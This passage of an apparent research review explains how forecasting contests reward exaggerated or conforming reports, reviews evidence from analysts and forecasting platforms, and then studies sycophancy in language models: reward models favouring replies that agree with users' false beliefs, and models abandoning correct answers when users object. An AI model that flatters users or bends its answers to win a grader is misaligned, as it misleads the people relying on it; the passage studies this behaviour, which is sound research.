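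Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* that when enough forecasters with the same information compete to be the most accurate, every equilibrium report is 0 or 1, and the share of forecasters reporting 1 approaches the true probability. Suppose 100 forecasters all know that rain has a 70 percent chance. About 70 of them say it will certainly rain, and 30 say it certainly won't. Each has a 1 percent chance of winning the prize, since 0.7/70 and 0.3/30 both equal 0.01. A forecaster who honestly reports 70 percent never wins, because someone else is always exactly right.

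This case matters for AI systems because many of them learn from much of the same data. It would also apply to a training method that drew many forecasts from one model and reinforced only the one with the best score, because all the forecasts would draw on the same knowledge. The model would not need to anticipate its other forecasts. Once some forecasts were 0 percent and others were 100 percent, training would never reinforce a forecast of 70 percent.

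Better scoring formulas don't fully solve the problem. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule for picking a contest's winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy, so they award the prize by lottery instead. Entrants in real contests have noticed that honesty isn't always the best way to win. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest on the data-science platform Kaggle to predict college basketball games. He modeled the games, modeled what his competitors were likely to submit, and then searched for the entry with the best chance of a top-five finish.

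### Whether more questions restore honesty

Monroe and colleagues show that honesty sometimes doesn't maximize a forecaster's chance of winning a contest, however many questions there are. People often defend contests by saying that luck averages out over many questions. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) correctly notes that "in the long run" honesty minimizes a forecaster's expected penalty, but this doesn't imply that honesty maximizes the chance of winning.

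Monroe and colleagues give a counterexample in which one forecaster is far ahead. Each question is a biased coin, and only this forecaster knows which way each coin leans. The rivals always say 50 percent. If each coin lands on its favored side 90 percent of the time, the honest report for that side is 90 percent, but the forecaster can improve its chance of winning by saying 70 percent. Its expected score is then worse but varies less, and a leader mainly needs to avoid a very bad score. They compare this to a sports team that slows the game down to protect a lead, while the team that is behind tries long shots.

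With 32 questions, the honest forecaster loses to the rivals if fewer than 23 coins land on their favored sides, while the hedger loses only if fewer than 20 do. Hedging is strictly better, but the gain is tiny because the honest forecaster's chance of losing is already only about 1 in 1,200. Hedging reduces it to about 1 in 180,000. A rational forecaster who cares only about winning would hedge, but the difference would hardly ever affect a training process that learns from wins and losses. The result is therefore better evidence against a general theorem than for a strong pressure on AI systems. It does show that a contest can produce conformity, since the leader moves toward the prior and toward the rivals.

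Monroe and colleagues also find conditions under which two forecasters report almost honestly. Each must have a realistic chance of winning but not too large a lead, and must be unsure enough of what the other will report. In a close race over many questions, one answer changes the total only slightly, and the chance of winning rises roughly in proportion to the score, so maximizing the chance of winning is almost the same as maximizing the score. Their bound on the distortion shrinks with the fourth root of the number of questions, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as many questions.

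However, more questions also make a close race less likely. If one forecaster is even slightly better, a long enough contest will make its lead safe, and the conditions for near-honesty no longer hold. A larger field causes a separate problem, because each forecaster has to beat the best of its rivals, not just a typical one. Monroe and colleagues expect that even equally good forecasters would then exaggerate, although they have not proved it. This case seems the most relevant to a public leaderboard with dozens of entries.

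Large fields reward noise even when nobody is strategic. Aldous simulated a tournament with 100 questions and 300 contestants, each of whom missed the true probabilities by a typical amount between 0 and 30 percentage points, in random directions. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

The reason is that the best forecasters give nearly identical answers and get nearly identical scores. The answers of less accurate forecasters vary more, and a few happen to err toward what actually occurs. If every event has a 50 percent chance, a perfect forecaster gets a total penalty of exactly 25. A forecaster who randomly says 40 or 60 percent has an expected penalty of 26, but still has about a 15 percent chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 300 contestants of mixed ability, Aldous expects the winner's penalty to be around 23.

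The result weakens when nobody is very accurate. With typical errors between 15 and 45 points, better contestants won more often, though the winners were still not concentrated among the very best. Aldous acknowledges that real forecasters share evidence and so make similar mistakes, while the simulated errors were independent. Still, the simulation implies that a developer who tests many candidate models and keeps the top scorer may be selecting for scattered forecasts, even if no model has learned to forecast strategically.

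### Betting on one scenario

So far the questions have been independent, but real questions often depend on a common event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) considers a system that has to predict, as of September 2024, the politics and economics of 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest system would estimate each probability under both results and average them, but a system would have a better chance of topping the leaderboard if it assumed one result and answered every question accordingly.

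Their worked example uses coins, but an election serves just as well. Suppose candidates A and B are equally likely to win, and there are 100 yes-or-no questions. If A wins, each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes, and if B wins, a one-third chance. The honest probability for every question is 50 percent. Three forecasters compete, and the lowest total Brier penalty wins:

| Forecaster | Probability stated | Expected penalty if A wins | Expected penalty if B wins | Average | Chance of winning |
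|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes A wins | 67% | 22.2 | 33.3 | 27.8 | 48% |
| Assumes B wins | 33% | 33.3 | 22.2 | 27.8 | 48% |
| Honest | 50% | 25 | 25 | 25 | 4% |

The honest forecaster has the lowest average penalty but almost never wins, because whichever candidate is elected, one of the gamblers has very probably assumed that result and finishes ahead.

The gamble works because the questions are correlated. If the 100 questions were independent coin flips, the forecaster who always says 67 percent would beat the honest one only when at least 59 came up yes, which has about a 4 percent chance. When the questions all depend on the election, the same answers beat the honest ones 48 percent of the time. Adding questions about the same election makes the honest forecaster's position worse, because the gambler who guessed right becomes more certain to finish ahead.

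Paleka and colleagues point out that the gambler may do better to assume whichever result makes the other questions easiest to predict, even if the other candidate is more likely to win.

Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2022* (2023) reports on a contest in which 508 people gave probabilities for 71 questions about the events of 2022. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, described estimating the chance of winning as the probability of being accurate divided by the density of competitors with similar predictions. This is almost exactly the payoff in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. Kupyn thought that other entrants were underrating the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also push inflation and asset prices away from the consensus. Kupyn therefore gave all these outcomes higher probabilities than each seemed to deserve on its own, "since last place was no worse than second",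 and expected that the entry would have done much worse than average if Russia had not invaded.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who came eighth, admitted in the entry to being deliberately overconfident. According to the form, entrants could gain no strategic advantage by reporting anything but their honest predictions. Stein-Perlman objected that this was false for anyone who cared only about the probability of doing very well.

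In 2025 Paleka and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether language models make such bets, partly because the models' forecasts were not very consistent with one another. To bet on an election, a system has to carry the same assumption through dozens of separate answers. But the same problem can arise without deliberate bets. If many models with different biases enter a leaderboard, the one whose bias happens to match the year's main event is likely to come first, and its score will overstate its skill.

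Paleka and colleagues recommend testing on several separate periods, each with its own starting date, so that no single event can decide the results of more than one. A system that bets on an even-odds event in each of four periods has a one-in-sixteen chance of guessing right every time, though with hundreds of entries some would still do so.

### The value of exaggerated reports

Exaggeration does less damage if the reader can undo it. Here, the reader can divide a report of 1.24 by 0.62 to recover the signal of 2. Lichtendahl and Winkler make the same point about probabilities. Forecasters who exaggerate look overconfident to someone who takes their forecasts at face value, but a decision maker who adjusts correctly can still be well calibrated, meaning that events the decision maker gives a 70 percent chance happen about 70 percent of the time.

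The average of exaggerated forecasts can be more accurate than the average of honest ones. In *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2013) found this for strategic forecasts in a contest where each forecaster has one piece of information that everyone shares and one that is private.

This is because every honest forecast includes the shared prior, which averaging does not remove. If the truth is 2 in the running example, the average of many honest forecasts is 1, while the average of many contest forecasts is 1.24, still too low but closer. Over all possible truths, the expected squared error of the average is 0.25 for honest forecasts and about 0.15 for contest forecasts, even though each individual contest forecast is slightly worse. The advantage appears even when a reader averages the forecasts of only two entrants.

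This is a good argument for tolerating exaggeration only if the reader has no better method than averaging the forecasts. A reader who knew the forecasts were honest could double their average and get 2. Witkowski and colleagues similarly reply that modern methods for combining forecasts, some of which push the average away from the middle, consistently beat simple averaging and can take advantage of honest reports. Honest forecasts combined using a sensible formula would then be at least as good as exaggerated ones.

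Decoding a single report is harder because the reader has to know how precise the speaker's information is and how strongly the speaker is competing. A report of 1.24 could come from a contestant with a signal of 2 or from an honest speaker with a signal of 2.48. Decoding may be impossible when forecasters have nearly the same information. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* finds that as private signals become more correlated, forecasters start choosing their reports partly at random. The average can still be informative. In the rain example, 70 reports of "certain" and 30 of "impossible" average to exactly 70 percent. But a user who asks one chatbot sees only one of those reports, and neither is close to the honest answer.

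## Evidence from human forecasters

A stock analyst has a reputation to protect and rivals to beat, so the reputational and contest models predict opposite distortions for the same person. Researchers cannot see an analyst's private information, so they cannot directly compare a forecast with the one the analyst would have made honestly. But they can measure the forecast's error once the outcome is known, and honest, shaded and exaggerated forecasts err in different ways.

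### The error-correlation test

The main field test uses the fact that an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its own error. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that the correlation is positive for forecasts made in their contest and negative for forecasts shaded toward the prior.

The table shows this for the running example, in which the prior mean is 0 and the signal is as precise as the prior. The error is the forecast minus the outcome. The outcome averages 1 after a signal of 2 and −1 after a signal of −2.

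| Way of reporting | Report after a signal of 2 | Average error | Report after a signal of −2 | Average error | Correlation of report and error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaded toward the prior | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.45 |
| Contest equilibrium | 1.24 | +0.24 | −1.24 | −0.24 | +0.23 |

In practice the prior changes with every company and quarter, so researchers have to control for what the public already knew. One way is to measure the forecast and the outcome as differences from the consensus, which is the average of the forecasts already published. If an analyst always multiplies the difference between their honest forecast and the consensus by k, the outcome will on average be 1/k as far from the consensus as the published forecast is.

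A forecaster who does not care about reputation or rank can still fail the test. Ottaviani and Sørensen note that when guessing too low is worse than guessing too high, or the reverse, the best forecast is generally correlated with its error.

### Smooth forecasts and close agreement

Economists call conformity to other forecasters "herding" and often call exaggeration "anti-herding". Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes, so low variance does not prove herding. An outcome is the honest forecast plus whatever the forecaster could not foresee. These two parts are uncorrelated, so the variance of the outcome is the sum of their variances. In the running example, the outcome has a variance of 1 and the honest forecast a variance of 0.5. The exaggerated contest forecasts have a variance of 0.76, which is also below 1, so forecasts that vary less than outcomes may still be exaggerated.

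Close agreement among forecasters is equally ambiguous. Marinovic and colleagues criticize a 2005 study for treating closely bunched forecasts with widely scattered errors as a strong sign of herding. Honest forecasters who don't copy each other produce the same pattern when their information is poor. If their signals are a ninth as precise as the prior, their forecasts have a variance of 0.1 and their errors a variance of 0.9.

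The test also has to use individual forecasts, because an average of honest forecasts stays too close to the prior and would look like extreme shading.

### Analysts and economists

Most of the early studies that ran the test found exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite Eric Zitzewitz's 2001 study as clear evidence of it. The study found that stock analysts' earnings forecasts in the I/B/E/S database exaggerated their differences with the consensus by an average factor of about 2.4. At that rate, if an analyst forecasts earnings 10 cents above the consensus, earnings will probably beat the consensus by only about 4 cents. The contest model would produce a factor this large if analysts' private signals were about a sixth as precise as the prior.

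Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, used a test based on how often forecasts exceed the outcome, not on how large the errors are. An honest forecast should exceed the outcome about half the time, whether it is above or below the consensus. In the running example, a contest forecast of 1.24 exceeds the outcome 63 percent of the time, while a shaded forecast of 0.5 does so 24 percent of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts systematically overshot the consensus in the direction of their private information. They call such forecasts "contrarian", but the analysts are exaggerating their private information.

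Their test is designed to withstand several problems that affected earlier work, including information shared among analysts, industry-wide surprises, and general optimism. Optimism, for example, makes forecasts above the consensus overshoot more often and forecasts below it undershoot less often, so averaging the two rates largely cancels its effect.

Marinovic and colleagues found exaggeration among economists too, in 1,318 forecasts of annual growth in US gross national product that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The correlation between forecasts and their errors was 0.41. They estimated that forecasters put a weight of 0.27 on their private signals, about twice the honest weight of 0.13. With information of that quality, a pure contest would produce an equilibrium weight of 0.32, so the estimate lies between the honest and contest weights, closer to the contest weight.

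The growth data are less informative than the number of forecasts suggests, because they cover only 33 years and an unexpected recession makes nearly everyone wrong in the same direction. Marinovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent observations. It also gives forecasters the same prior every year, although public information about the economy changes. In the 1990s, Michael Keane and David Runkle argued that many apparent biases are not statistically significant once researchers allow for shared errors. The findings on analysts are stronger because Bernhardt and colleagues, like Zitzewitz, designed their methods with this objection in mind.

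### Careers and boldness

If forecasters conform to protect their reputations, those with the most to lose should conform most. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts, and also over bold forecasts, even after controlling for accuracy. In a 1998 version of the paper, they reported that older analysts deviated more from the consensus and tended to publish earlier, when there were fewer forecasts to copy. Judith Chevalier and Glenn Ellison (1999) found that younger mutual fund managers likewise held more conventional portfolios.

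Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, likewise found that analysts with more experience, a better record or a larger employer were more likely to make bold forecasts. But these analysts may know more, which would make their honest forecasts bolder too. Marinovic and colleagues mention that the bold forecasts in Clement and Tse's data were also more accurate, which fits this explanation. The firing pattern is better evidence of an incentive to conform, because it concerns how employers treat boldness among equally accurate analysts.

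In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters*, Lamont found that as economists in the *Business Week* survey became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate. Better information cannot explain why the forecasts became more radical, because they also became less accurate. Lamont concluded that reputation affected the forecasts. Stark (1997), in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, repeated the analysis on a survey that does not publish forecasters' names and got results that contradicted Lamont's.

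Marinovic and colleagues doubt that anonymity makes forecasters honest, so the difference between the anonymous survey and the public one may not measure the effect of publicity. Industry experts told them that forecasters often send the anonymous survey the same numbers they have prepared for publication. Forecasts in the anonymous survey were, if anything, more dispersed.

In 1999 David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum proposed that some firms pay their economists partly for publicity, which goes to whoever is right when others are wrong. In their model, forecasters with identical information still make different forecasts. They found that economists' distance from the consensus varied by type of employer, as the model predicts. Comparing employers ties boldness to rewards more directly than comparing ages does, although different kinds of firms may also have different information.

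*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reported strong herding by analysts after they changed employers, but no significant overall effect on accuracy. The paper suggests that they may be responding to an unfamiliar workplace. So an analyst's tendency to conform can change with circumstances, even if analysts as a group exaggerate.

### Disputes over the evidence

Later studies disagree partly because they use different tests. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* used mergers between brokerage houses, which can change the number of analysts covering a company. In its model, adding forecasters makes forecasts less dispersed if forecasters want to be close to one another, and more dispersed if they want to stand apart. It found strong evidence of an incentive to herd. But this method infers motives from the spread of forecasts, so it tests whether forecasts were honest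 less directly than forecast errors do.

Analysts respond to one another. Cohn and Juergens (2014) estimated that when one analyst publishes a forecast one cent above another's latest, the second analyst raises theirs by 0.21 to 0.36 cents. They tried to separate this influence from news that reached both analysts, and they found no support for either herding or anti-herding driven by career concerns. A response of this size need not be conformity. In the running example, an honest forecaster moves from 1 to 0.67 after an equally well-informed forecaster reports 0, which closes a third of the gap.

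A more basic objection is that random noise can look like herding. Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, studied what common herding tests show when forecasters ignore one another. Some of these tests check whether forecasters far from the consensus later revise toward it. If a forecast is high partly by chance, the next one will probably be lower, and the forecaster will appear to be herding. Tests can also mislead when some forecasters update only occasionally, because the consensus then contains news they have missed, and moving toward it makes their forecasts more accurate.

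Noise has the opposite effect on the error-correlation test. A forecast that is too high by chance has a positive error, so noise looks like exaggeration. In the running example, adding noise with a variance of 0.15 to honest reports produces a correlation of 0.23, the same as in the contest equilibrium. Clements uses "noise" broadly, to include differences in forecasting models, in long-run beliefs, and in how people weigh their information. Clements applied several tests to US forecasts of growth and inflation from 1981 to 2013 and found little evidence of either herding or anti-herding.

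In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt show how much the choice of test can matter. They studied forecasts for nine currencies between 1995 and 2024, with an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency. A test based on revisions indicated herding in 86 percent of cases when they used the current consensus, but in only 44 percent when they used an earlier one. A test based on errors found neither herding nor anti-herding in 51 percent of cases, and the rest pointed to anti-herding more often than to herding. They conclude that forecasters differ mostly because of differing views and noise, with some overreaction to news.

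Overreaction is a serious alternative to the contest model. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2018) found in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that individual forecasters typically react too strongly to new information. A forecaster who overestimates the value of a private signal will put too much weight on it, even with no wish to stand out. Marinovic and colleagues accept that overconfidence could also explain their results on growth forecasts. The error-correlation test can show that a stated forecast goes too far, but it cannot distinguish a strategic forecaster from one who sincerely believes the forecast.

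On balance, the field evidence favors exaggeration over conformity, especially for stock analysts. It is much weaker on why they exaggerate.

### A laboratory test

Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty by supplying the private information themselves. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) did so in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, with 94 participants who played as reporters or evaluators. Each round used a ball with a colored shell, which was the reporter's signal, and a hidden core, which was the truth. The ball was equally likely to come from either of two urns. In the informative urn the shell always matched the core, and in the uninformative urn the shell's color was unrelated to the core's.

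The reporter chose a plan for what to tell the evaluator about the shell. The evaluator then saw the report and the core and estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. Reporters earned more when this estimate was higher, so they wanted to seem well informed. Evaluators earned more for accurate estimates.

Blue was always the more likely core, at 60 percent in one treatment and 80 percent in the other. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say "blue", but those who saw an orange shell could say either color. After an orange shell, the core is probably orange in the first treatment but still probably blue in the second. In theory, therefore, reporters can be truthful in equilibrium in the first treatment, while in the second they should always say "blue". The table gives the results once participants had experience with each treatment:

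| | 60% of cores blue | 80% of cores blue |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an orange core after an orange shell | 67% | 43% |
| Truthful plans with human evaluators | 49% | 37% |
| Truthful plans with trusting computer evaluators | about 66% | about 34% |

As predicted, reporters were less truthful when the prior was stronger. But they hid orange signals about half the time even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. And when theory predicted that none of their plans would be truthful, more than a third were.

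Individual reporters varied widely around the averages. About 41 percent mostly misreported in both treatments. Another 30 percent were mostly truthful in both, which Meloso and colleagues attribute to a dislike of lying. Only 15 percent switched between truth and misreporting as they should according to the theory.

Evaluators also departed from the theory by drawing stronger conclusions from a report of "blue" in the 80 percent treatment, when they should have drawn weaker ones because reporters misreported more there. When a reporter said "blue" and the core was orange, the right estimate given how reporters behaved was 44 percent, but evaluators estimated 30 percent on average. They seem to have treated accurate reports as honest and inaccurate ones as dishonest, though in this treatment a reporter could often be more accurate by hiding the signal.

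Meloso and colleagues then replaced the human evaluators with computer programs. When the programs always treated reports as truthful, reporters chose truthful plans more often in the 60 percent treatment, where honesty earned them more, but not in the other treatment. When the programs started with uncertainty about reporters' honesty and updated from experience, reporters behaved much as they had with humans. Trust can therefore support honesty, but only when the reporter's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the prior.

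The design allowed reporters to misreport only toward the expected color, so the study could detect conformity but not exaggeration. Its results therefore do not contradict the field studies.

### Forecasting platforms

Online forecasting platforms score people by published formulas, but their incentives can conflict with honesty. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) examined several platforms, including Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, and proved that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper. In some cases, a forecaster could expect a better score by stating a probability much higher than they believed. Good Judgment also recruited its "superforecasters" from the top 2 percent of the platform's users, which gave ambitious users a reason to care about rank. Metaculus tournaments paid prizes for the top few places, which encouraged the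 kind of distortion that contest models predict.

Other rules rewarded conformity. Some platforms compared each forecaster's Brier penalty with the average penalty of everyone else and added up the differences. Sempere and Lawsen show that under this rule, a user who knows nothing about a question should copy the average forecast instead of leaving the question blank. Suppose one user says 20 percent and another says 80. Their average penalty is 0.34 whatever happens, while a user who copies their average of 50 percent gets a penalty of 0.25 and so gains 0.09. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on Metaculus, thought that a new user could reach its top 100 within a few months just by copying the community median.

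Copying makes the community forecast slow to react to news, because people who copy to collect points rarely return to update their forecasts. A platform can encourage the same users to conform through its points system and to exaggerate through its prizes.

Scoring can also affect which questions people answer. If a platform ranks users by their average Brier penalty, someone who averages 0.16 should skip every question whose true probability is between 20 and 80 percent, even if they know that probability exactly, because answering would raise their expected average. Users might therefore avoid the uncertain questions that other people most need help with.

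Ranking forecasters against one another gives them a reason to withhold useful evidence, or even to mislead their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen observe that most forecasts on Good Judgment Open came with blank comments, perhaps for this reason. They do not consider deliberate deception an urgent problem on such platforms, but point to fake polls on the betting site PredictIt as a warning. After one such poll in 2017 showed the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow, the price of a bet on Stabenow fell from 78 cents to as low as 63.

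These are mostly arguments about what the rules reward, not measurements of how many users respond to them.

### From forecasters to trained models

Analysts exaggerate when they forecast a company's earnings, and everyone eventually learns what those earnings were. The closest parallel in AI is a system that developers rank against others on questions with known answers. A human rater who compares two chatbot replies often never learns which was right, so the analyst studies are poor evidence about that kind of grading.

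Meloso and colleagues explain that if evaluators in their game trusted reports but never saw the core, they would always rate a report of "blue" above one of "orange", because blue shells are more common in the informative urn. The ratings would be 55 percent for "blue" and 44 percent for "orange" in the 60 percent treatment, and 62 and 29 percent in the 80 percent treatment. Reporters would then do best to say "blue" every time. The experiment did not include this version, although it is closer to the position of a rater without an answer key.

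Findings about forecasters' careers apply to AI systems only where grading creates similar incentives. A language model has no job to lose, but a rater who marks down unusual answers more than their accuracy justifies gives it much the same incentive to conform that young analysts faced. Human forecasters also know the consensus and often know their rivals, so they can plan how much their forecasts should differ from others'. A model in training may not have this information, so it learns to give unusual answers only if it happens to produce some and they earn higher rewards.

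Sempere and Lawsen also point out that platforms give incentives to people whose character and habits already exist, whereas training helps form the system itself. Many of the laboratory reporters told the truth even when it cost them money. Developers cannot assume that a model will do the same, because the training that rewards its answers can also weaken any tendency it had toward honesty.

The error-correlation test can be applied to any AI system that makes numerical forecasts with known outcomes. However, language models often give somewhat different answers to the same question, and this noise would look like exaggeration. A researcher could reduce the problem by averaging many of the model's answers to each question before running the test.

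## Experiments on reward models trained from pairwise comparisons

Raters who compare chatbot replies rarely have an answer key, so the yes-men model predicts that they will reward replies close to their own opinion. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an influential 2023 paper by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, found a related pattern in the comparisons developers use for training: replies that matched the user's beliefs were more likely to win, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters' preference for agreement does not by itself show that training will make a model agree more often, though many researchers have since blamed sycophancy on training from human preferences. Shapira and colleagues worked out when such a preference will have that effect, then tested the prediction on reward models.

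### When training raises agreement

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. Ideal training at strength β multiplies the probability of an answer with score r by e^(βr). Let M₁ be the average of this factor among the agreeing answers and M₀ the average among the correcting ones. After training, the share of agreeing answers is

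p M₁ / (p M₁ + (1 − p) M₀),

which is larger than p exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If training is light, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the formula simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β p (1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers).

Light training therefore raises agreement when, among the answers the model already gives, those that agree with the user score higher on average. In the moon question, where the model starts with Jupiter 20 percent of the time and Jupiter's lead is 0.85, training at β = 0.1 raises Jupiter's share to 21.4 percent. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. If the model almost always gives the right answer whatever the user says, light training adds little agreement.

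Stronger training gives more weight to the highest scores and less to the average. Suppose a model agrees with the user half the time and corrects the user the other half. Every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 90 percent are dull and score 0, and 10 percent are brilliant and score 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, so under weak training (β = 0.1) their share rises from 50 to 51 percent. Under stronger training (β = 1), their share falls to 15 percent because of the brilliant corrections.

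The effect of best-of-N selection can reverse in the same way. With the same model, keeping the best of four answers produces agreement 77 percent of the time, because most sets of four contain an agreeing answer and no brilliant correction. Keeping the best of 64 does so only 4 percent of the time. If a few agreeing answers had very high scores instead, heavier selection would favor agreement, so a developer cannot safely predict the result of heavy optimization from average scores alone.

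### Why a majority of votes is not enough

Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement need not rise even if raters usually vote for it, because a reward model converts a win rate P into a score difference of ln(P/(1 − P)) rather than simply counting votes. This difference grows very large in magnitude as P approaches 0 or 1. An answer that wins 60 percent of the time leads by only 0.41, while one that wins 1 percent of the time trails by 4.6.

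Suppose 90 percent of a model's agreeing replies are friendly, and raters prefer them to a correction 60 percent of the time. The other 10 percent are so groveling that raters prefer them only 1 percent of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54 percent of all comparisons. But the agreeing replies score 0.09 lower than the corrections on average, because the friendly ones score only slightly higher than the corrections and the groveling ones score far lower. Light training will therefore make agreement rarer.

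Heavier training would increase agreement in this example. Once β passes about 0.1, training has made the groveling replies so rare that the outcome depends mainly on the friendly ones. The theorem is a good reason not to infer the direction of training from a vote count, but a few disastrous replies would not protect a heavily trained model from sycophancy.

The argument also assumes that a single score per answer can reproduce the raters' choices. Real raters may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can match. Shapira and colleagues show that the prediction still holds if the raters' lean toward agreement is large enough compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if all win rates lie between 10 and 90 percent and the reward model's estimates of them are off by two percentage points on average, an average lead above 0.22 is enough. This corresponds to a steady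 win rate of about 56 percent.

### How often reward models favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models on trivia and common misconceptions, and replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions. The rates were similar in all three models, the largest of which had roughly 17 times as many parameters as the smallest. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat. In others the user challenged the AI's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The lean toward agreement was slightly stronger with the challenges.

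Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the reward model's preference for agreement or correction predicts behavior. They sorted the prompts by which kind of reply the reward model favored, then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and corrected the user more often on the rest, which were the majority. So whether optimizing against a reward model increases agreement depends on the prompt. Accordingly, the agreement penalty they propose is zero wherever the reward model already favors correction.

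They also found that a public model agreed with false beliefs more often overall after reinforcement learning than before. This is a little surprising if most prompts favor correction. Training may have changed the model's behavior more on the prompts that favor agreement, or its developers may have used a reward model with different preferences.

The 30 to 40 percent figure may be too high or too low for released systems. Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of reply by telling a model either to support the user or to put accuracy first. They did not control for length or tone, so the reward models may partly have been rewarding an encouraging style. Some of the questions are also odd tests of sycophancy. One is "What is your favorite color?" with blue as the suggested answer, which leaves no factual error to correct. The reward models had at most about 7 billion parameters, while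 commercial developers often use much larger ones.

### Where in training agreement appears

If preference training causes sycophancy, models should show little of it beforehand. Earlier studies gave conflicting results. Ethan Perez and colleagues found in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions before any preference training, and that the training neither increased nor removed this tendency. A year later, the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of their tests on OpenAI's models and found hardly any sycophancy before instruction training.

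In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers were measuring two different behaviors. They tested 13 versions of open models from five families. Each family starts with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers. For two families they could also test the next stage, direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model, making the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

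They used multiple-choice questions and read the probability of each option from inside the model. This let them separate two quantities that a simple count of changed answers mixes together:

- The lead is how far the model's own answer is ahead of the option the user suggests, measured as a difference in log-probability.
- The push is how much of that lead disappears when the prompt includes the suggestion.

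The model switches to the suggested option only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Suppose a base model's correct answer has a lead of 1 and the suggestion produces a push of 1.5, so the model switches. If later training raises the lead to 6 and the push to 3, the model no longer switches, even though the push has doubled. In the experiments, later training multiplied the typical lead by 2 to 20, mostly without a matching rise in accuracy. A model can therefore look less sycophantic because all its answers have larger leads, including the wrong ones.

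The first behavior is deference to a claim that appears in the prompt with the question. Yao and colleagues found it in every base model. The base models already gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor's claim moved them more than a claim from a stranger described as nearly always wrong. Later training mostly kept this order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two suggestions, the base model and the released model trained from it ranked the suggestions in the same order.

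Merely mentioning an option makes a model more likely to choose it, and this accounts for much of the deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" doesn't endorse B, but it had at least half the effect of a professor's statement that the answer is B.

The second behavior is giving up an answer when the user objects to it in the next message. Base models mostly kept their answers when the user said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", especially answers they held firmly. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and 6 to 52 percent of the fifth they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative instead, the trained models switched to it on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came before the question, it changed only 12 to 52 percent of answers.

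Yao and colleagues argue that models learn to defer to a claim in the prompt during pretraining and to give in to an objection during later training. Preference training is usually blamed for both, but models already gave in to objections after supervised fine-tuning, before they had learned from any comparison between answers. In the Tülu 3 family, the supervised version gave in the most, and preference training reduced the problem. In the OLMo 2 family, the tendency to give in grew at every stage. These opposite results fit the amplification theorem well, since preference training can increase or decrease agreement depending on which answers it favors.

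This does not fully rule out comparative grading as a cause of conformity. Developers often have other chatbots write the examples for supervised fine-tuning, and those chatbots may have learned to conform from their own preference training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their study which part of training produces which behavior. They also tested mainly models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which answered with a single letter and no reasoning.

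### Agreement learned from neutral pairs

Preference training can also make a model agree with users more, even when the preference data do not favor agreement. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied OLMo 3, an open model with public training data. They picked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then had the user object in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32 percent of the time after DPO.

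In nearly half of the DPO data, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote every chosen answer, and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote every rejected answer. Nobody had compared the answers, and the developers assumed that the large model's were better. Training on these pairs alone raised the switching rate to 35 percent. When Blank and colleagues reversed the labels, so that the small model's answers counted as the better ones, the rate fell to 0.6 percent.

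The obvious explanation is that the chosen answers agreed with users more. Blank and colleagues tested this using Shapira and colleagues' own definition of agreement, with another AI model as the judge:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Chosen answers that agree with the user | 5.9% |
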